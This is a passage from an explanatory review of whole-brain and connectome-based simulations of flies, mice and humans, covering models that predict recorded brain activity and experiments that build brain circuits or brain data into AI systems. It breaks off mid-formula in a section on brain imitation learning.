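The first equation pulls the voltage back towards its resting value, V_rest, of −52 millivolts unless the input pushes it away. T is 20 milliseconds and sets how quickly this happens. The second equation makes the input itself fade, with τ at 5 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes, returns to its resting voltage and can't spike again for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike reaches the neuron's targets 1.8 milliseconds later and changes the input of each one by

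w = W × (number of synapses) × (+1 or −1).

A connection with 20 synapses is therefore twice as strong as one with ten. The connection's sign depends on which chemical the neuron releases, which other researchers had trained software to predict from the electron microscope images. Shiu and colleagues made a neuron inhibitory, so that its spikes discourage its targets from firing, if more than half of its release sites appeared to use either GABA or glutamate. They made all other neurons excitatory.

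They took nearly all the remaining numbers from earlier work on flies. They adjusted only W, the effect of a single synapse, setting it to 0.275 millivolts, which made one motor neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. With these values, a single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 or more synapses. An average neuron in this map has about 390 synapses in total, so most neurons will fire only when several inputs arrive close together.

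The model's neurons don't fire until someone switches some of them on. Shiu and colleagues mostly switched on taste neurons, because the map contains the whole feeding circuit, from the taste neurons to the motor neurons that move the mouth. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a tube-like mouthpart. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. Switching on the model's sugar neurons activated between 45 and 455 neurons, depending on how strongly the sugar neurons fired, and made MN9 fire, as expected.

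### What the accuracy figures count

For the largest test, Shiu and colleagues used the model to predict which of 106 neuron types, activated alone, would make MN9 fire. They then bred flies in which red light activates only one of these types, a technique called optogenetics, and watched whether the segment lifted. They tested ten flies for each type.

| | Segment lifted | Segment did not lift |
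|---|---|---|
| Model predicted lifting | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no lifting | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Eon Systems probably drew on this result when it announced its own fly. The announcement, reprinted by Human Progress, says the earlier model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". But only 14 of the types lifted the segment, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. The model found 10 of those 14 types and wrongly predicted lifting for only one other type, which is more informative than its overall accuracy.

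The model was right on 91% of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check. Without the 106-type screen, in which most answers were an easy "no", it scored 84%. The predictions were mostly yes-or-no answers about whether a neuron responds or matters to a reflex, so these scores do not measure how closely the model's behaviour matches a fly's over time. Shiu and colleagues also do not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate.

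Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Biologists had thought that one group of taste neurons, Ir94e, attracted flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding on weak sugar but could not completely block the response to strong sugar. Experiments with real flies confirmed both predictions. In another test, the model predicted that only one of two groups of touch neurons would strongly activate a neuron that triggers grooming, even though both connect directly to it. Recordings confirmed this. The group that strongly activates the neuron connects to it through 103 synapses and the other through 78, but in the model the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect.

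The errors mostly came from features that Shiu and colleagues had left out. The model was wrong about Phantom, an inhibitory neuron type that makes real flies extend the proboscis. Phantom may work by silencing another inhibitory neuron, but silencing has no effect in a model where every neuron is already silent. The model was also wrong about Usnea, which seems to need neuropeptides to work. Some errors could also come from treating excitatory connections as inhibitory, or the reverse. When Shiu and colleagues made glutamate excitatory instead of inhibitory, the false alarms in the screen rose from 1% to 16%, and the model no longer predicted that bitter tastes suppress feeding.

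To find out how much the real map contributed, the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random while keeping the same overall mix of strong and weak connections. Sugar neurons activated MN9 in every simulation with the real map, but in only one of 100 with shuffled strengths. The map clearly carries the signal to the right place. But this is a weak test, because even strong sugar stimulation activates fewer than 0.4% of the neurons, and a scrambled network would rarely activate any particular one. A map that was accurate only in the feeding circuit would also pass.

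This success may also be partly due to the choice of animal. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault points out that brains vary little from one fly to the next and that their wiring drives much of a fly's behavior. Learning plays a much larger part in the mammalian cortex. The same method might therefore do worse on a mouse, unless the map recorded how experience had changed the strengths of the mouse's synapses.

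### Training the numbers that a map leaves out

Researchers who lack data on neurons' properties can give every neuron the same ones, or they can have a computer find them using knowledge of what the circuit does. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) takes the second approach for the part of the fly's brain that detects motion.

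Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The fly's eye repeats the same small circuit across its surface, so they could assemble the wiring from partial maps and tile it across 721 columns. They gave neurons of the same type the same properties, which left 734 unknown numbers. Two for each type set its resting voltage and how quickly it responds, and the rest set the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types. Without the map, the model would have had well over a million unknowns.

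Lappalainen and colleagues then gave the model video clips and used the standard training method of deep learning to adjust the 734 numbers until the model could estimate how things in the clips were moving. A small additional network, the decoder, computed this estimate from the neurons' activity. The decoder received the activity at only one instant, so the simulated fly neurons had to make the comparisons between successive moments needed to detect motion.

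Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model from the same wiring, without using recordings of neurons, then compared the predictions of the best ten with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Biologists already knew whether 32 types of cell respond more to light turning on or to light turning off, and the ten models' typical prediction was right for all 32. The models also identified T4 and T5, the fly's best-known motion detectors, and correctly predicted that their main input cells do not detect motion.

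Removing one ingredient at a time showed what each contributed:

- With the full wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, the model still predicted the light preferences well but did poorly on motion.
- With training but only a rough map of which cell types connect, it predicted neural activity poorly.
- With the signs and the individual connections but no synapse counts, it could tell which cells detect motion but not which direction each one prefers.

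The wiring and the training task therefore provided different information. Neither was enough alone, and even together they left some ambiguity. Real T4c cells respond to upward motion. Among the 50 trained versions, one group preferred upward motion, a second preferred downward motion, and a third had no preferred direction. Their average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The second group had the direction backwards but its error was only 0.4% higher than the first group's, so good performance is a weak guide to whether a model works the way the brain does. A single recording from a T4c cell would be enough to identify the correct group. The versions in that group also had the correct light preferences for two of T4c's input cells.

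The method should work best where each neuron connects to few others. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, whose true activity they knew. They copied each network's wiring but not its connection strengths, then trained the copy on the same task. When neurons had 10% of the possible connections, the activity of the copy and the original correlated at 0.85. At 80%, the correlation was only 0.38. But when the copy started with even rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density tested. Maps that record something about synapse strength, as expansion microscopy may allow, could therefore make these models much more reliable.

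A modeller also has to know what the circuit is for. Biologists have studied motion detection in flies for decades and could state the task precisely. Nobody can yet state the task for most of a mammal's cortex, which limits how well this method can reveal unknown principles for AI.

### Eon's fly in a simulated body

In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. Alex Wissner-Gross, the company's co-founder, told followers that this was neither an animation nor a "reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology" but a copy of a biological brain making a body move, as Futurism reported. (Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results.)

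Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is far more modest and describes the project as a combination of existing brain and body models. Philip Shiu, lead author of the 2024 brain model, now works at Eon and helped build the virtual fly.

| Part of the demonstration | Where it came from | Role of the wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to taste and dust | Shiu's brain model | Drives them |
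| Choosing to turn, speed up, groom or eat | A few of the brain model's output neurons | Drives them, through links that Eon set by hand |
| Leg movements while walking | Existing controllers trained to imitate real flies | None |
| Vision | Lappalainen's model | Produces activity that hardly affects behaviour |
| Body with 87 joints | NeuroMechFly, an existing fly model | None |

Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes information between the body and the brain model. Touching sugar with a leg or the proboscis activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons on the antennae. Eon then reads a few output neurons. DNa01 and DNa02 set the steering, another neuron sets the forward speed, and MN9 triggers feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, and they work in groups.

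Eon Systems compares this to driving, where someone who knows the positions of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake can predict a lot about the car's path without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it also shows how much the simulation depends on software outside the simulated brain. The brain sets roughly where the fly goes, while controllers that someone else trained control how its six legs move. Wissner-Gross was right that the walking isn't a recorded animation, but it comes from a trained policy that mimics biology.

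The blog post *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes rebuilding part of Eon's demonstration in about three days from Eon's description and the published brain code, even though Eon had not released its link between the brain and the body. This shows that other people can reuse the earlier academic models, but it also suggests that Eon had added relatively little.

The video angered some neuroscientists. Kenneth Hayworth, who has long advocated preserving brains for future uploading, called it misleading. In his view, a true upload of a fly would have to show all of its 100,000 or more neurons behaving as they do in a real fly doing the same thing. That would require measurements of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, which could take years or decades to collect. Others replied that Eon had credited its sources and explained its shortcuts. Both sides have a point, because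 Eon's promotional claims lack the candour of its technical post. In the post, Eon warns against taking the simulated fly as proof that wiring alone is enough to reproduce a fly's behaviour, and acknowledges that the model largely lacks learning, hunger and other internal states that change how a real fly reacts.

Wissner-Gross also argued that since a fly brain can now control a body in simulation, doing the same for a mouse is a question "of scale, not of kind". The demonstration doesn't support this, because the fly model relied on decades of research identifying which neurons control steering, grooming and feeding, and on ready-made software for the legs. A larger computer would not provide either of these for a mouse.

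Eon could learn more by running the same virtual fly with shuffled connections. Judging by Shiu's control, feeding should almost always fail, because the sugar signal would not reach MN9. But any walking the shuffled brain triggered would probably look just as natural, because the leg controllers would be unchanged.

### Flies that play video games

A second wave of demonstrations followed the release of the male fly map in September 2026. People posted videos of the simulated fly brain playing Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber, a virtual reality game in which players slice blocks in time to music. Others had it control a robot or trade cryptocurrency.

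The new map includes the nerve cord, so modellers can extend their simulations below the neck. Mineault calls this a potential "game changer" for simulations. But the map does not show how much force a given motor neuron should produce at a given joint.

Mineault examined the demonstrations with available source code and found that most did not complete the loop from sensation to movement and back. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration said that it was overtrained on one song and failed on others. It made little use of what the fly saw, so it had more or less memorised a sequence of moves. In other projects, people placed a flexible trained network between the connectome and the game, or trained the connectome's own connection strengths. Mineault concludes that the connectome is irrelevant in those cases.

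In 2026 neuroscientists made the same point with a deliberately absurd experiment. They connected a model of the roundworm's nervous system to a simulated fly body. Random links carried signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. The researchers left the worm's wiring unchanged, but trained a separate network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for six legs. The simulated fly walked much like a real one, with similar joint angles and leg coordination. A worm has no legs, and it has fewer neurons in total than a fly has motor neurons for its legs. The trained network had learned to produce the walking, and the worm's wiring only supplied a varied enough signal. The researchers thought that random wiring would have worked equally well.

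Lifelike movement is therefore very weak evidence for a brain model if any trained software lies between the brain and the muscles, and the same applies to playing games. A more convincing test would keep the model's connection strengths and its links to the body fixed, and compare the simulated neurons' activity in a new situation with recordings from real flies.

### Real wiring against scrambled wiring

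Even when a model includes trained parts, a good control can show whether the real wiring helps. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough control so far. Jin and colleagues used the female fly's brain map as the core of a controller for a simulated body. At each step, every neuron receives the states of its inputs, weighted by synapse count and sign. A small trained network, shared by all neurons, then updates each neuron's state. They also trained the parts that feed in the senses and read out the movements, and a short set of numbers for each neuron representing properties the map doesn't record.

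The controller first learned to imitate an existing one and then improved through reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues trained three alternatives the same way. The first was a randomly rewired version of the map in which each neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections. The second was a completely random network with the same numbers of neurons and connections. The third was an ordinary layered neural network with more trainable parameters than the fly model. The table shows each simulated fly's average heading error in degrees.

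| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turning at 4 radians/s | Turning at 7 radians/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Rewired map | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random network | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Ordinary neural network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

The real wiring did best in every condition, and the rewired map's errors were 39% to 63% larger than the real wiring's. It also learned faster during the imitation stage. This is better evidence than a video of a walking fly, because the rewired map had the same training and number of connections. The advantage is modest, though. The fly still walked with the rewired map, so most of the ability came from training. The rewired map also did worse than the ordinary network in three of the four conditions, which suggests that a brain-like number of connections doesn't help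 without the right pattern.

The comparison wasn't perfectly matched, since the real map had signed synapse counts while every connection in the rewired one had the same strength. Jin and colleagues therefore also tested the real map with equal strengths, and report that it still outperformed all the alternatives.

It is harder to say which features of the wiring help. Jin and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory. Shiu and colleagues had assumed it was inhibitory, and their predictions got worse when they made it excitatory. About a quarter of the fly's neurons release glutamate, so a large share of the connections in Jin's model may have the wrong sign. The model still walked well, so training can evidently compensate for such errors. The advantage may come more from the map's general organisation, such as its left-right symmetry or its clusters of closely connected neurons, than from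 the exact circuits of a fly. Rewiring destroys both the general organisation and the exact circuits, so a finer control would keep the symmetry and the clusters and shuffle only the connections within them.

These results are encouraging for AI research, but narrow. A fly's wiring was a better starting point than scrambled wiring for controlling a fly's body, the task evolution shaped it for. The results don't show that the same wiring would help with language or mathematics.

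### A model that learns

Unlike an animal, the fly models above don't learn while they run. Any training sets their parameters beforehand, and the connections then stay fixed. A model from Dartmouth College, MIT and Stony Brook University has synapses that change while it runs. Anand Pathak and colleagues published it in *Nature Communications* in 2025.

The model learns by trial and error to sort patterns of dots into two categories. In an earlier experiment, monkeys had learned the same task while researchers recorded their neurons. Hodžić writes in *Computational model discovers new types of neurons hidden in decade-old dataset* that the model and the monkeys improved at about the same pace. MIT News describes their progress as almost equally erratic. Pathak and colleagues did not fit the model to the monkeys' recordings but compared the two afterwards.

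The model described in Technology Networks' *Computational Model of the Brain Matches Animals in Learning* has four parts: a cortex, a brainstem, a striatum (a deeper region that helps choose actions) and a group of cells that release bursts of acetylcholine. Early on, these bursts add noise to the model's choices, so it tries different answers. As it learns which answers are right, connections in the cortex and striatum grow stronger and suppress the noise, making its choices more consistent.

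Unexpectedly, about 20% of the model's neurons signalled the wrong category, and they grew stronger as learning went on. Pathak and colleagues first took this for a quirk of the model, but when they went back to the monkey recordings, they found neurons that did the same and had gone unnoticed for about a decade. Earl Miller of MIT, a co-author, thinks that such neurons may keep alternatives available in case the rules change. That explanation is speculative, but the discovery is strong evidence for the model, because its makers could not have tuned it to match a pattern they didn't know about.

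The matching pace of learning is weaker evidence, because it depends partly on how much each success or failure changes the model's synapses, a number its makers have to choose. They also revised the design until it met several constraints known from real brains, including how rhythms synchronise neurons. Hodžić reports that the model's brain waves emerged without anyone designing them in. But Neuroblox's *Biomimetic Model of Corticostriatal Micro-assemblies*, a tutorial by the model's developers, builds part of the model with a brainstem component set to drive the cortex at 16 cycles a second, within the "beta" range that the researchers reported, so in that version at least, the rhythm is an input. It is more interesting that the model's cortex and striatum became more synchronised as it learned, as they did in the monkeys.

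Several of the researchers founded a company, Neuroblox.ai, to use such models in drug development, so they have a commercial interest in the model's success. An independent group could test the model by giving it a new task without changing its settings, then comparing its learning with that of animals not used in earlier comparisons.

Pathak's model does not use a measured connectome. The tutorial builds the cortex from small circuits in which five excitatory neurons compete through one inhibitory neuron, then links them randomly, with a 1% chance of a connection between any two excitatory neurons in different circuits. A shuffled-wiring control would make little sense here, since the detailed wiring is already random. If the model is broadly right, the general layout and the rules for changing synapses matter more for this kind of learning than the exact connections, and researchers might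 be able to borrow a learning algorithm from the brain without mapping all of it. However, the model's learning rules come from existing physiology, so it shows what known rules can do on a simple task and does not reveal a new one.

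## Models trained to predict recorded brain activity

The models described so far all began with assumptions about how a brain's parts work, such as a wiring map or a learning rule. Neuroscientists can also start from recordings of brain activity. They train an artificial neural network to predict what an animal's neurons did next from what the animal saw or what its neurons did a moment earlier. The network's parts don't have to resemble real neurons. The researchers then test the network on recordings withheld from training, such as responses to a new video.

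The best of these models can now reproduce some standard laboratory measurements. Training on more recordings improves them, but slowly. Even a very accurate model may work quite differently from the brain whose activity it predicts.

Most studies score a model by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, where 1 is a perfect match. No model can reach 1, because neurons respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same thing. Some researchers therefore divide the score by an estimate of the highest correlation possible, which makes it much higher. Scores also depend on which neurons are included. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* describes recordings of 29,608 neurons in mice, but its analysis covers only the 14,504 that responded reliably to repeated images.

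### Forecasting a zebrafish brain

The Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark (ZAPBench) is a public forecasting test. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (*ZAPBench*, 2025) created it by filming the calcium activity of a six-day-old zebrafish for about two hours. They held the fish's head still, projected moving patterns beneath it, and adjusted the patterns' speed in response to its attempts to swim. The recording covers 71,721 neurons in 7,879 frames, one every 0.9 seconds.

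A forecasting model receives either 4 or 256 frames (about four minutes) and predicts the next 32 (about half a minute). The fish saw nine types of display. For eight of them, developers train on 70% of the recording, use 10% to choose between versions of a model, and test on the rest. They use the ninth only for testing. The score is the average gap between the predicted and recorded brightness of each neuron.

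Lueckmann and colleagues compared several models with two simple baselines. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average, and the other predicts the neuron's usual response at the same point in the display. Most models beat both baselines overall. But when the models had only four frames of input, 53 of 120 runs beat the second baseline at the end of the half-minute prediction window.

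With four minutes of past activity, a simple model that forecast each neuron from its own past alone did about as well as models that combined information from many neurons. This is surprising, since neurons influence one another. Lueckmann and colleagues suspect that the multi-neuron models failed to use those influences.

The scoring also favors cautious forecasts. When it is hard to predict whether a neuron is about to become active, the safest forecast is its typical level, so a forecast can have a low error and still look nothing like real activity. Lueckmann and colleagues suggest also checking whether the predicted activity varies the way real activity does. They don't know the lowest error any model could achieve, so it is unclear how much models could still improve.

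### A model that transfers between mice

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, predicted neurons' activity from what the animal was watching. They recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice. Their network has four parts:

- The first uses the position of the mouse's eye to work out what it sees on the screen.
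- The second uses running speed and pupil size to estimate how alert the mouse is.
- The core, which is the largest part, picks out visual features.
- The readout combines those features into a prediction for each neuron.

Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice. They then froze it and fitted only the other three parts to four new mice. For comparison, they trained complete networks from scratch on each new mouse.

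The shared core reduced the amount of recording needed. With it, models reached a normalised correlation of 0.65 on new natural videos using less than 30 minutes of data per mouse, while networks trained from scratch needed more than an hour. The core also helped with artificial patterns that were absent from all of the model's training data. For drifting striped patches, models with the core reached 0.55 after 16 minutes of natural video, while networks trained from scratch again needed over an hour. Different mice evidently process what they see similarly enough for data from one to help predict another's brain activity.

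The model covers only excitatory neurons in part of the visual system, in mice with their heads clamped. Wang and colleagues also fitted it to the mouse in which the MICrONS project later mapped a cubic millimetre of cortex. They used the 512 numbers that the readout had learned for each neuron to predict which of 11 anatomical types it belonged to, and were right 32% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. A companion study used the same numbers to help predict which neurons connect to each other. Activity therefore gives some information about wiring, but emulating a mammal would require inferring activity from wiring, which is harder.

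### Predicting human fMRI

Meta's TRIBE predicts a person's fMRI responses to films and podcasts. It processes the pictures, sound and transcript with three separate existing AI models, without retraining them. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, then combines the three models' internal activity over time. A final layer turns the result into a predicted response for each part of the brain.

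d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *TRIBE*, trained the first version on four people who had each spent over 80 hours in a scanner, mostly watching the sitcom *Friends*. It won the 2025 Algonauts competition for predicting brain activity, ahead of 262 other teams. Its average correlation was 0.32 on an unseen season of *Friends* and 0.21 on unfamiliar films, where the runner-up also scored 0.21. On a silent Charlie Chaplin film it fell to 0.17.

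Noise accounts for part of the shortfall. If r is the correlation between one person's responses to two viewings of the same film, the highest score a model could reach is

√(2 / (1 + 1/r)).

If r is 0.2, for example, the ceiling is about 0.58. After dividing their correlations by the ceiling, d'Ascoli and colleagues got an average of 0.54, which they describe as 54% of the explainable variance. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the correct figure is closer to 29%.

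The second version, TRIBE v2, predicts responses in people whose scans it was not trained on. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, trained it on 452 hours of scans from 25 people and tested it on 695 others. It predicted responses more accurately than a simpler, linear model that used the same AI features. In the cleanest dataset, its predictions correlated at almost 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice as well as a typical participant's own scan did. This comparison favors the model, because a single scan contains a lot of measurement noise and the model's output contains none. Still, being able to predict the average response makes the model useful for planning experiments.

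After extra training on up to an hour of a new person's scans, TRIBE v2 predicted that person's responses two to four times as well as a linear model trained only on those scans. Newer models may already do better on narrower tasks. *RABBiT* (2026) describes a model built for speech that predicted activity in visual regions better than TRIBE v2 did when both received only sound, though TRIBE v2 was designed to use pictures as well.

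### Adding the wiring

None of these predictors uses a wiring map as an input. ZAPBench should eventually show whether a map would help, because the researchers also imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. But specialists were still proofreading the map from those images when Lueckmann and colleagues published the benchmark in 2025. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a forecasting program that learned a network-wide correction in place of the missing map.

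The best evidence that wiring improves prediction still comes from the fly's motion-detection circuit, where Lappalainen's models did much worse without synapse counts. Wiring could help less on ZAPBench, because signals pass between neurons in a few milliseconds and can cross a hundred or more synapses between frames. A faster recording would be a fairer test of whether the wiring map improves prediction.

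Models of whole human brains use much coarser wiring, which researchers estimate with a type of MRI that traces bundles of nerve fibres. In *Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation*, Luppi, Sanz Perl and colleagues (2026) built a separate model for each of 100 people, 19 macaques and 10 mice. Each model represents brain regions as simple oscillators and links them only where the anatomy shows a connection. An algorithm adjusts the strength of each link until activity in the simulated regions rises and falls together as it does in that individual's fMRI.

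Most earlier models allowed only cooperative links, in which activity in one region raises activity in another. Luppi and colleagues also allowed competitive links, in which activity in one region lowers activity in another. The algorithm made 25% of the links competitive in people, 38% in macaques and 28% in mice. With competitive links, the average correlation between simulated and real patterns of coordination rose from 0.51 to 0.74 in people and from 0.61 to 0.75 in macaques. Luppi and colleagues also report that models with competitive links matched the particular individual better.

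The higher correlations are not very strong evidence by themselves, because the algorithm tuned the models to match those same patterns and competitive links gave it more freedom to do so. The models also alternated more realistically between periods when regions work together and periods when they work apart, which is more convincing because nobody had tuned them to do that. A competitive link still doesn't show that one region's neurons inhibit another's, since signal delays or changes in blood flow could produce the same effect in fMRI.

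### How accuracy grows with data

The largest study of scaling in single-neuron recordings is *OmniMouse*, by Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026). They combined 323 recording sessions from 73 mice, covering more than 2.3 million neurons, and trained models of several sizes on all or part of the data. The correlations in the table are not corrected for noise.

| Task | 8 sessions, 5 million parameters | 323 sessions, 5 million | 323 sessions, 80 million | 323 sessions, 300 million |
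|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast one second from past activity | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The same, with the video | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Predict neurons from 256 others | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| The same, with the video | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Infer gaze, pupil size and running speed | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Training the smaller model on forty times as many sessions raised its forecasting score by 0.04, or less than 0.01 per doubling of the data. Scores on tasks that included the video rose about twice as much. Making the model larger helped up to 80 million parameters but made little difference beyond that. Large language models kept improving with size because their developers had vast amounts of text, but Willeke and colleagues conclude that brain models are short of recordings.

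The fMRI results are similar. TRIBE v2's accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the hours recorded per person, with no plateau so far. On such a curve, each doubling of the data brings the same gain. At $1,000 an hour, going from 60 to 120 hours of scans costs $60,000 per person, and the next equal gain costs $120,000.

More of the same data may not be enough. The earlier studies that Willeke and colleagues review differ on how well brain models scale. Some found that differences between recording sessions limit the benefit of adding more sessions. Another found that larger vision models matched behaviour better but did not match neural activity any better. Willeke and colleagues hope that richer data will eventually produce sudden new abilities, as they say happened with language models, but their own results show only gradual improvement.

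### Prediction and explanation

A model can predict brain activity accurately without revealing how the brain works, because many different mechanisms can produce the same recordings. Suppose neuron B always fires just after neuron A. A may be exciting B, or a third neuron that nobody recorded may be exciting both, with a longer delay to B. Both explanations predict the recording equally well. Silencing A would distinguish them, since B would stop firing only if A was exciting it. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly argue that passive recordings often cannot determine the parameters of a whole model, and they call for more experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off.

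The same ambiguity exists inside a predictor. Let h be the list of features that a network has extracted and R the readout weights, so that the prediction is y = Rh. For any invertible matrix M,

y = Rh = (RM⁻¹)(Mh).

Suppose a network predicts brain activity by applying a linear readout R to its internal features h. For any invertible matrix M, a second network with features Mh and readout RM⁻¹ would make exactly the same predictions. Good predictions therefore give no reason to think that a particular feature in the network corresponds to anything in the brain.

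TRIBE v2 shows that a model can predict brain activity and still differ greatly from a brain. In people, the visual cortex forms a map of the visual field, and the auditory cortex is arranged by pitch. Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, gave the model the standard stimuli for finding these maps, and neither map appeared. Preferred pitch varied by only 0.14 octaves across the model's auditory cortex, compared with two octaves when Strawa ran the same analysis on a test model with a built-in pitch map.

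The visual map is missing because TRIBE averages its video features over the whole picture to save memory, which discards their position. Strawa found no equally clear reason for the missing pitch map. The model did place sensitivity to motion correctly. Of the 1% of points that responded most to motion, 22% lay in the known motion area, which covers only 0.42% of the cortex.

A more basic problem for AGI research is that these models predict what an adult brain does, not how it learned to do it. Wang's recordings were made while mice watched videos for about an hour, and contain little about the learning algorithm that shaped their visual cortex. TRIBE takes its features from existing AI models, so it can show where in the brain similar features appear, but is unlikely to reveal a method that those models lack.

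Jain and Lichtman would reply that a simple account of the brain is the wrong kind of explanation to look for. Evolution has filled brains with accidents and makeshift solutions, so such an account may not exist. They propose to define understanding as the ability to simulate a circuit's activity, predict what happens when someone silences neurons or cuts connections, and generate realistic new wiring maps.

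A good predictor also allows experiments that would be impossible in an animal. The MICrONS mouse is dead, but researchers can still show its model any number of new videos. To test whether such experiments are reliable, Wang and colleagues fitted the model to responses to natural videos from three mice whose data had not been used to train the core. They then predicted which pattern angle each neuron would respond to most strongly, and compared the predictions with recordings of the same mice watching moving noise patterns. For the 11% of neurons predicted to be most selective for angle, the typical error was 4 degrees. For a broader 43%, it was 7 degrees.

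This is a real success because the model was not trained on these patterns, although neuroscientists already knew that such neurons prefer particular angles. TRIBE v2's virtual experiments likewise recovered known results, such as which regions respond most to faces and places. Some laboratories already run a harder test, in which they use a model to design a new experiment and then carry it out on the living animal.

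None of these tests involved silencing neurons or cutting connections. A network trained only on intact brains had no examples of either in its training data, so it could predict ordinary activity very well and still be wrong about which parts of a circuit matter, which is what a developer who wants to borrow the circuit needs to know. Shiu's fly model has the better record on this kind of question so far, because it correctly predicted the effect of switching on most of the neurons that trigger feeding.

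## Experiments that put brain data or brain circuits into AI systems

To test whether brain data improves AI, and not just predictions of brain activity, researchers have to add it to an AI system and compare that system with a similar one that lacks it. Some have built in a component that works like part of a brain, while others have trained networks to match brain recordings or used a connectome as a network's wiring. Many of these experiments found gains, but nearly all used small networks, and some gains disappeared under a fairer comparison.

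### Components modelled on the brain

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Many of its neurons respond to edges at a particular angle. In 2020 Joel Dapello and colleagues put a model of V1 in front of standard image classifiers, and training changes only the classifier. The model first picks out edges with a fixed bank of filters. The software draws the filters' angles and sizes at random from ranges measured in real neurons. The model then imitates the two main types of V1 cell and adds noise like that in real neurons' responses.

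Dapello and colleagues wanted to make image classifiers more resistant to adversarial attacks, which are changes to an image that people barely notice but that are chosen to make the classifier fail. Under such attacks, a standard network classified 16% of images correctly, and the same network with the V1 model in front classified 51% correctly. The V1 model improved accuracy by only about one percentage point on images with ordinary damage such as blur, and it lowered accuracy on clean images from 76% to 72%. When the researchers removed one feature of the V1 model at a time, removing the noise did the most harm. That weakens the case for copying V1, because engineers can add noise to a network without knowing anything about brains.

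Noise probably doesn't fully explain the robustness. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes a noise-free version for small images that also models the stages of vision before V1. *Beyond topography* (2025) reports that image networks also become more robust when training pushes them towards a brain-like spatial layout.

In 2017 Sanjoy Dasgupta and colleagues based a hashing method on the fly's sense of smell. Hashing gives each item in a database a short code so that a computer can quickly find similar items. In the fly, about 50 types of input neuron connect more or less at random to about 2,000 Kenyon cells, and inhibition then silences all but the most active 5%. The cells that remain active act as a label for the smell. The fly's circuit first expands the data into many more numbers, whereas ordinary hashing reduces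 it to fewer.

On three standard datasets, the fly's method found similar items more accurately than a common random method with codes of the same length, especially when the codes were short. Neither method learned from the data, and the comparison left out the better hashing methods that do. A control with shuffled wiring would add little, because these connections are close to random in real flies. The principle was useful without a complete map of the fly's brain, but similarity search is a narrow task.

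*From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (Li, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) describes FlyVision, a more ambitious attempt to use a fly circuit. FlyVision is based on the general design of the fly's visual system instead of its exact connections. It has separate pathways for increases and decreases in brightness, and it passes signals repeatedly through the same circuits. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of photograph, the best version scored 66.5%, compared with 69.3% for ResNet18, a conventional network trained in the same setup.

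Li and colleagues emphasise that FlyVision has only 3.7 million parameters, a third as many as ResNet18. But a large FlyVision model needs 14.8 billion operations per image, about four times as many as ResNet18. Engineers had built better small networks without fly data. MobileNetV2, which Google designed for phones in 2018, scored about 72% with 3.4 million parameters and less than a twentieth of FlyVision's operations. FlyVision beat ResNet18 by about one point on chest X-rays, but the two networks differ in many ways besides the fly circuit. Showing that the circuit caused the improvement would require comparing FlyVision with a version whose circuit design was scrambled.

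### Branwen's proposal

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, has proposed training AI systems to predict brain activity as well as human behaviour, and calls this brain imitation learning. In Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Adam Marblestone, who heads the research organisation Convergent Research, credits Branwen with the idea and explains it with an image classifier. Normally the classifier learns only to give the right label. A developer could add a second task, so that training minimises

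total error = labelling error + λ × error in predicting brain activity,

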